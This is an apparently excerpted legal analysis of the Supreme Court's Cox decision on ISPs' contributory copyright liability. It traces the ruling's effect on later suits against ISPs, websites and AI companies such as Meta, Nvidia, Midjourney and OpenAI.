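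Kagan had told Clement that this definition was inconsistent with *Twitter* and *Smith & Wesson*. By adopting it, Sotomayor accepted an important part of the labels' legal theory, but she rejected their claim because they had not proved enough about what Cox knew.

### One household and one regional ISP

In Sotomayor's view, the labels could not prove that Cox knew who was infringing. She called this an "informational gap", because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it.

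Her first example was a single-family home that has drawn three notices. Under Thomas's rule, Cox is not liable, even after three hundred notices, because it did not encourage the family to infringe and internet access has substantial lawful uses.

Sotomayor's approach requires a closer look at what Cox knew. She assumed that after three notices, someone was substantially certain to use the connection to infringe again. That was generous to the labels, given Cox's figures on how often its warnings worked. Even so, Cox would not know which member of the household was responsible, or whether a neighbor was. She concluded that no reasonable jury could find that Cox intended to help that person.

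Thomas's rule gives the same result for a regional ISP that buys its connection from Cox and serves 10,000 homes. For Sotomayor, the regional ISP is like the distributors in *Smith & Wesson*. Cox does not control the ISP, which buys a lawful product and passes it on to many users, some of whom will misuse it.

Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose each of the 10,000 homes independently has a 0.1% chance of infringing in a given month. The chance that at least one will infringe is above 99.99%, even though any particular home is very unlikely to. So near-certainty that someone will misuse a connection this large is no sign that Cox meant to help anyone do it.

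The argument is less convincing for a household, where only a few people could be responsible. Under the Restatement passage Sotomayor quoted, the test is whether the defendant knows that a result is substantially certain, and a defendant can know that without knowing who will bring it about. Sotomayor had raised this problem herself in December, when she asked Rosenkranz why it mattered who in a home was infringing if Cox knew that someone there was and kept supplying the connection. In March she treated the fact that Cox didn't know who it was as enough to defeat the labels' case.

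A more persuasive reason not to hold Cox liable is that it could not stop the infringer without disconnecting everyone else in the house. Ochoa thought the Court should have said clearly that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged infringement. But this argument is about the harm done by acting on a notice, and it would apply even if Cox knew exactly who in the house had infringed.

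### When the two tests give different results

The tests give different results when an ISP knows who is infringing. Suppose a subscriber who lives alone calls Cox after a suspension. He tells the technician that he downloaded the music himself and intends to continue, and the technician restores his service. This is plausible because Cox's suspended subscribers had to speak to a technician.

Cox would not be liable under Thomas's rule, because restoring ordinary service neither encourages infringement nor makes the service unfit for lawful use. Under Sotomayor's approach, a jury might infer that Cox intended to help the infringer, because it would know who he was and what he planned to do. The same is true of the customer whom another ISP had cut off for piracy. Sotomayor also gave the example of an ISP that sells a connection to a company it knows runs a website containing only pirated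 works.

Even in these cases the labels might lose under aiding-and-abetting law. Kagan wrote in *Smith & Wesson* that it was "far from clear" that knowingly selling to rogue dealers could ever count as aiding and abetting by itself. She stressed, in a passage excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that the manufacturers sold to everyone on equivalent terms, as Cox did. At the argument in Cox's case, she asked Clement about a manufacturer that is certain a particular dealer is supplying traffickers. He thought this would probably satisfy the common law's test for intent. Rosenkranz took the opposite view of a customer Jackson described, who is addicted to infringing. He said that the common law also requires a culpable act, and that selling to everyone on equal terms isn't one.

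Sotomayor did not say which of them was right, so a court using her approach would have to decide a question the Court avoided in *Smith & Wesson*.

Sotomayor's answer on the household also weakens her complaint about the safe harbor. If notices cannot show who is infringing, an ISP that receives only notices faces little risk of liability under her approach either. Most accounts in the labels' case were residential, and her reasoning would protect Cox for nearly all of them. The safe harbor would matter mainly when an ISP had further evidence, such as a customer's confession. That is a larger role than Thomas's opinion left it, but it would give ISPs only a modest incentive to terminate repeat infringers.

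### A clear rule with weak reasoning

Cotropia and Gibson concede that Thomas mischaracterized the precedents and that his opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", but they still consider the decision a good one. They think lower courts had no coherent basis for holding companies liable for passively carrying data, and had confused the conditions of the safe harbor with the common law of liability. They argue that the new rule is workable and reaches the right result for ISPs.

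They accept that an ISP can now serve a customer who announces that he will pirate music. They point out that the power company, the telephone company and a store that sells network cables would also escape liability, and they think any other line would be "impossible to administer".

Barrett had raised the same comparison in December, when she asked what would happen if copyright owners began sending notices to the electric company. Clement answered that the DMCA reflects a special concern with internet companies, and that an ISP provides the means of infringement. The first distinction depends on the purpose of the safe harbor, which is disputed. The second is weak, because online piracy requires electricity as well as an internet connection.

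Still, "impossible" is too strong, because trademark law has had a similar knowledge standard since *Inwood* in 1982. But the labels' case shows that such a standard can work badly when a court applies it to about 57,000 accounts at once. Rosenkranz complained in his rebuttal that the labels had never proved that any specific person was a known infringer, or sorted the accounts by what Cox knew about each. Sotomayor's approach would have required that kind of proof, which would have made mass lawsuits much harder to win but would not have ruled out every claim.

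Ochoa preferred Sotomayor's approach because it would have kept the existing case law while still protecting Cox. But he counted the clarity of Thomas's rule among the decision's few benefits. An ISP can now be fairly sure it is safe from contributory liability if it sells ordinary service and does not promote infringement. Under Sotomayor's approach, it would also have to worry about what subscribers tell its technicians, and might instruct the technicians not to ask.

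That clarity hurts copyright owners when an ISP knowingly serves a committed pirate. Rosenkranz answered that the owners can sue the pirate directly. Suing is more realistic against one known infringer than against tens of thousands of unknown ones, but the ISP may be the only one who knows who the infringer is. If a subscriber confesses to an ISP technician, the labels see only an IP address and need a court's help to get his name.

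## What has the ruling changed in other lawsuits?

In its formal judgment, dated March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court reversed the Fourth Circuit's decision and sent the case back. It also ordered the labels to pay Cox $11,599.75 in costs, almost all of it for printing. By June 1 the Fourth Circuit had told the trial court to enter judgment for Cox, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

The Fourth Circuit also reversed a ruling by Judge O'Grady, apparently the 2022 one on the hard drive, that denied Cox relief from the original judgment. Bloomberg Law mentioned only the Supreme Court's decision as the reason, so Cox seems to have won that appeal without any finding that the labels' evidence was misleading.

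The labels had similar suits pending against several other ISPs, and copyright owners had brought contributory infringement claims against websites and AI companies. Most of the ISP suits have failed. Results in the other cases are mixed, and many of the rulings decide only whether a complaint describes a valid claim, not whether the claim is true.

### Grande

The labels sued Grande, a Texas ISP owned by Astound Broadband, in 2017. In 2022 a federal jury in Austin found it liable for willful contributory infringement of 1,403 recordings and awarded $46.8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away*. That was about $33,000 per recording, a third of the rate in Cox's case. In October 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld the liability finding but ordered a new trial on damages.

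The Fifth Circuit had relied on Judge Rushing's opinion in Cox's case, quoting her statement that a company is culpable if it supplies a product to someone it knows will use it to infringe. Once the Supreme Court had rejected that view, Grande's liability could hardly stand on the same reasoning. On April 6, 2026, in *Grande Communications Networks, LLC v. UMG Recordings, Incorporated* (2026), the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the case in light of *Cox*. The Supreme Court often does this, without deciding who should win, when a new decision may affect a ruling it has been asked to review.

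The Supreme Court's April order removed the liability finding against Grande Communications. The Fifth Circuit had already thrown out the $46.7 million in damages in 2024, although Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, Supreme Court wipes out Grande Communications’ $47M music piracy* described the April order as undoing that award.

On July 29 the labels told the Fifth Circuit that they would stop arguing the merits because of the new standard, Music Business Worldwide reported. They had offered to dismiss the suit with prejudice, which would prevent them from bringing the claims again, if each side paid its own costs. Grande refused and asked the court for a judgment in its favor.

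Grande Communications argued in its *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court’s Decision* (2026) that the labels could not now switch to a claim of inducement. The labels' lawyer had told the jury that they "don't need to prove inducement or encouragement of infringement", and they had taken the same position on appeal. They had made the same choice in Cox's case. It was reasonable while courts accepted material contribution, but it left the labels with no alternative claim.

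Grande Communications added that an ISP does not have to show that it *discouraged* infringement. In its view, warnings and suspensions matter only as evidence that the ISP did not encourage infringement. This is a litigant's argument, but it fits Justice Thomas's opinion.

The remaining dispute is mostly over money. Grande had to post a bond to guarantee payment of the $46.8 million while it appealed, and it says the premiums cost about $4 million. The labels replied that Grande had never substantiated the figure, and that it could have asked to end the bond in October 2024, when the damages award was thrown out, but waited until August 2025. The objection about the delay has some force, but only for the premiums from those ten months. The labels also want any payment reduced by $191,618 in expert costs that Grande already owes because of what the trial court called a "meritless" motion.

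### Verizon, Altice and RCN

On April 22, 2026, the labels and two larger ISPs, Verizon and Altice, agreed to end their cases. The labels had sought $2.6 billion from Verizon and $1.6 billion from Altice, which now calls itself Optimum, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026). Both dismissals were with prejudice, and each side paid its own costs.

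In some ways the labels' evidence against Verizon looked stronger than their evidence against Cox. According to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*, they said Verizon had received more than 100 notices each for over 500 subscribers. In the Cox case, they had included any subscriber with three notices. A hundred notices would have been strong evidence under the Fourth Circuit's old test, but the number does not matter under Thomas's rule.

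Record labels settled a suit against another ISP, Frontier, in 2025, before the Supreme Court agreed to hear Cox's appeal. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels and ISP Frontier Settle Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reported that the parties did not disclose whether Frontier had paid anything. Film companies that had brought similar claims dropped a suit against the ISP RCN in April 2026, and their case against WideOpenWest ended a month later.

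That left the labels' own suit against RCN, which has been in a New Jersey federal court since 2019. Around the start of September 2026, Van der Sar reported in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that RCN had asked the court to reconsider a 2020 order and dismiss the case. RCN says that rightsholders have dropped every other case of this kind against an ISP, though the case of Grande, which also operates under the Astound brand, was still formally open at that point.

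RCN, which calls its case "virtually identical" to Cox's, has an easy argument on contributory liability because it sold ordinary internet access. But the labels also claim vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court did not address. On that claim, RCN relies on the Fourth Circuit's ruling that flat monthly fees are not profit from infringement. That ruling may persuade a New Jersey court but does not bind it, because New Jersey is in the Third Circuit. In *Stemtech*, the case about stem cell photographs, the Third Circuit let a jury infer that infringement had attracted customers.

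RCN's case could give the labels another chance to argue vicarious liability against an ISP. They would need evidence that piracy attracted customers to RCN or made them pay more, which they failed to provide in a full trial against Cox. Gathering it would take time, because in May 2022 a magistrate judge halted depositions until the parties resolved their disputes over documents. The halt is still in force after at least 20 letters to the court about these disputes. RCN accuses the labels of keeping the case alive to pressure it into a settlement.

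### Websites that ignore notices

Thomas's rule covers providers of services in general, so websites have invoked it too. Unlike ISPs, websites usually store the infringing files and can delete them without cutting anyone off from the internet.

Six days after the Supreme Court ruled, a federal court in California let a photographer's company proceed with its suit against Twitter, now X, on all three of its theories of copyright liability. The company said it had sent more than 100 takedown notices and Twitter had done nothing. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), the court said in a footnote that *Cox* was different because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

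Frankfurt Kurnit concluded that a platform may still face a claim if it ignores specific notices. That accurately describes what happened in this case, but the reasoning may not last, because Thomas did not make warnings a condition of avoiding liability. X has many lawful uses, and ignoring a notice is not the same as encouraging someone to infringe. A higher court could easily reject the footnote and still allow a claim that X itself infringed or profited from infringement it could control.

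X is also using *Cox* in Nashville, where it has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by music publishers.

A Ukrainian web host called Virtual Systems had less success. The American television company DISH accused it of ignoring more than 500 notices while pirate services streamed DISH's channels from its servers. The host did not respond to the suit, and in November 2025 DISH won a default judgment of $41.85 million. Virtual Systems later argued that *Cox* had undermined the judgment, but in the fall of 2026 Judge Barbara Jacobs Rothstein in Seattle refused to reopen it, as Van der Sar reported in *Judge Won’t Let ‘DMCA-Ignored’ Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*.

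Rothstein rejected the argument because a later change in the law does not normally reopen a final judgment, and because this judgment also rested on vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. She therefore did not have to decide whether the host would be contributorily liable under the new rule. It might well be, since Virtual Systems admits that some of its marketing used the phrase "DMCA-Ignored", which is much closer to StreamCast's "#1 alternative to Napster" than to anything Cox told its customers.

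### AI companies' own copying

*Meta, NVIDIA already cite Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright suits, reported on March 27 that Meta and NVIDIA had already cited the ruling in court. Authors and publishers accuse the two companies of using pirated works to train AI models.

*Cox* has little bearing on the central accusation in copyright suits against AI companies. A company that downloads a book without permission and copies it into a training set is a direct infringer, unless it has a defense such as fair use. The copyright owner doesn't have to prove that the company intended to help anyone else infringe. The ruling matters when a company is accused of being responsible for infringement by other people, such as customers who download a pirated dataset or users who ask a chatbot for a copyrighted text.

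Eminem's publisher, Eight Mile Style, sued Meta over 243 songs in the music libraries of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On June 16, 2026, a federal court in Michigan let the publisher continue with its direct claim, that Meta itself had copied and stored the songs, but found its contributory and vicarious claims inadequate, according to Bloomberg Law's *Eminem Publisher Advances Core Copyright Claims Against Meta* (2026). The court also relied on *Cox* to dismiss a separate inducement claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style LLC et al v Meta Platforms Inc et al* (2026) explains that the court treated inducement as a way of proving contributory infringement, not as a claim of its own.

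Several suits against Meta concern BitTorrent, which Cox's subscribers also used, and Meta's position in them is like that of the subscribers rather than Cox. The adult film companies Strike 3 and Counterlife allege that Meta torrented at least 2,396 of their films between 2018 and 2025 to train AI models, and that it uploaded films to other users to speed up its own downloads. Meta answered that the companies had not shown which models it trained on the films.

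Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that they did not need to. In her *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, issued on June 11, 2026, she wrote that the torrenting was itself the alleged infringement, regardless of what Meta did with the films afterward.

Meta also argued that employees, contractors or visitors might have downloaded the films for themselves. It cited *Cobbler Nevada*, the case about the foster care home, which Cox had tried to use as well. O'Grady had found that case irrelevant to an ISP. It is more relevant to Meta, which was the account holder, like the home's owner. But Lee thought the film companies had shown more than an account in Meta's name. On a single day, linked addresses had torrented cartoons, television shows and pornography whose file names shared a key term, which suggested that a program was collecting them.

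Only 157 of the 6,008 alleged downloads came from addresses the companies identified as Meta's corporate ones. They linked the rest to Meta by comparing patterns of activity. These allegations were enough at this stage, when a judge has to accept a complaint's factual allegations as true, but the companies will have to prove the link later. Lee denied Meta's motion in full, so the contributory and vicarious claims also survived.

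Another judge in the same district, Vince Chhabria, refused to dismiss a contributory claim based on Meta's uploads. The business publisher Entrepreneur Media says that Meta got its works from torrenting networks and necessarily uploaded them in the process, which helped other people infringe. MLex's *Meta fails to dismiss Entrepreneur Media's US copyright claims* (2026) reported the ruling on March 30.

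Meta had already sent Judge Chhabria a letter about *Cox*, but his opinion does not cite the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Meta’s motion to dismiss Entrepreneur Media’s contributory infringement claim* (2026) pointed out that much of his analysis concerns what Meta knew, while the Supreme Court now requires intent. The opinion is therefore weak evidence of what *Cox* allows. Entrepreneur Media may still have a good claim for direct infringement even if the contributory one fails, because a person who uploads a book provides the work itself, while Cox provided only a connection.

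Chhabria has also let a group of authors add a contributory claim to *Kadrey v. Meta*, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim but has biting criticism*. (Despite the headline, the authors requested the amendment.) Meta won a ruling in 2025 that training on their books was fair use, which made the torrenting claims more important. MLex noted that *Cox* may have limited effect on those claims, because the authors object to Meta's own use of BitTorrent. Chhabria will hear argument on February 25, 2027, on whether to decide them without a trial, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported.

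### Nvidia's scripts

The most detailed ruling on how *Cox* applies to AI tools came on May 5, 2026, in a suit by three authors against the chipmaker Nvidia. They say that Nvidia infringed directly by training its own models on pirated books. Their second claim concerns copying by Nvidia's customers. They say that Nvidia gave customers scripts, or small programs, that automatically downloaded and prepared The Pile, a training dataset that included about 196,640 books.

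Nvidia thought *Cox* defeated the claim. The scripts came with the NeMo Megatron Framework, software for building AI models, and NVIDIA (2026) argued that the framework was a general-purpose product with substantial legitimate uses. It added that the authors had not alleged any advertising or other encouragement to infringe.

Judge Jon Tigar, also in the Northern District of California, let the claim continue on both grounds that Thomas had left open. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) summarizes his reasoning. On inducement, he held that advertising is just one way to encourage infringement, and that writing and distributing code to download copyrighted files could be another. On tailoring, he looked at the scripts instead of the whole framework. The plaintiffs alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement.

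If courts judge a large software product as a whole, they will almost always find substantial lawful uses, so a company could protect a feature made for piracy by putting it inside such a product. But if courts examine each feature separately, many ordinary products may turn out to contain one with few lawful uses. Tigar's approach seems right for these scripts, because Nvidia allegedly wrote them to fetch one dataset, while Cox gave every customer the same connection to everything online.

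The authors could still lose on the facts. The Pile contains more than the books, so Nvidia may be able to show that customers had lawful reasons to download it. Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the authors to try again. They had shown that Nvidia controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop customers from getting pirated books or that access to The Pile attracted customers.

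### Image and video generators

Suits over what AI systems produce are harder because it can be unclear who the direct infringer is. If a user asks for a picture of a famous cartoon character, a court could decide that the user, the AI company, or both made the copy. *Cox* helps the company only to the extent that the claim depends on the user's infringement.

On May 22, 2026, a federal court in California allowed Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to pursue claims of direct and secondary infringement against the makers of Hailuo AI, a Chinese program that can generate near-perfect likenesses of their characters. The court found both claims plausible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

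Disney and Warner are in a similar dispute with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. In July, Midjourney asked for judgment against the studios' contributory claims, arguing that neither had alleged any "affirmative encouragement" to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims over the intentional promotion of infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported. Both sides are right about the rule, so the outcome should depend on what Midjourney did to promote its product.

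### How copyright owners have changed their claims

Some plaintiffs have dropped claims that *Cox* made hard to win. Music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic withdrew part of their case in April 2026. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) gives the ruling as the likely reason.

News publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York went further, agreeing to drop their claims that the two companies had materially contributed to infringement by users. The New York Times and the Daily News then asked to replace those claims with new theories against Microsoft, including that it had "tailored" its systems to contribute to infringement by OpenAI rather than by users. They took the word "tailored" from Thomas's opinion, and it might describe a computer system built for one customer even though it doesn't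 describe an internet connection.

In August, Judge Sidney Stein refused to let the newspapers add a new contributory infringement claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He found that they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints, so his ruling does not mean that the theory behind the new claim is wrong. He dismissed their old material-contribution claims with prejudice, as they had agreed.

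Another publisher, Ziff Davis, fared slightly better. Stein dismissed its active contributory claim with prejudice, but he dismissed its claims about several newer models, including GPT-5, without prejudice. Ziff Davis could therefore refile a contributory claim about those models if it finds evidence that meets the new standard.

In their July letter about Grande, the labels also quoted the US Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, as calling the ruling "cataclysmic".

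Congress could give copyright owners a different remedy by requiring ISPs to block piracy websites. TorrentFreak reported that several lawmakers were working on such bills in 2025, before the Supreme Court ruled. The law could allow blocking orders even if the ISP had done nothing wrong, so courts would not need to decide its intent. Households would also keep their internet connections. But blocking would be less effective against peer-to-peer sharing, because the files are on users' own computers and blocking a website removes only one way of finding them.
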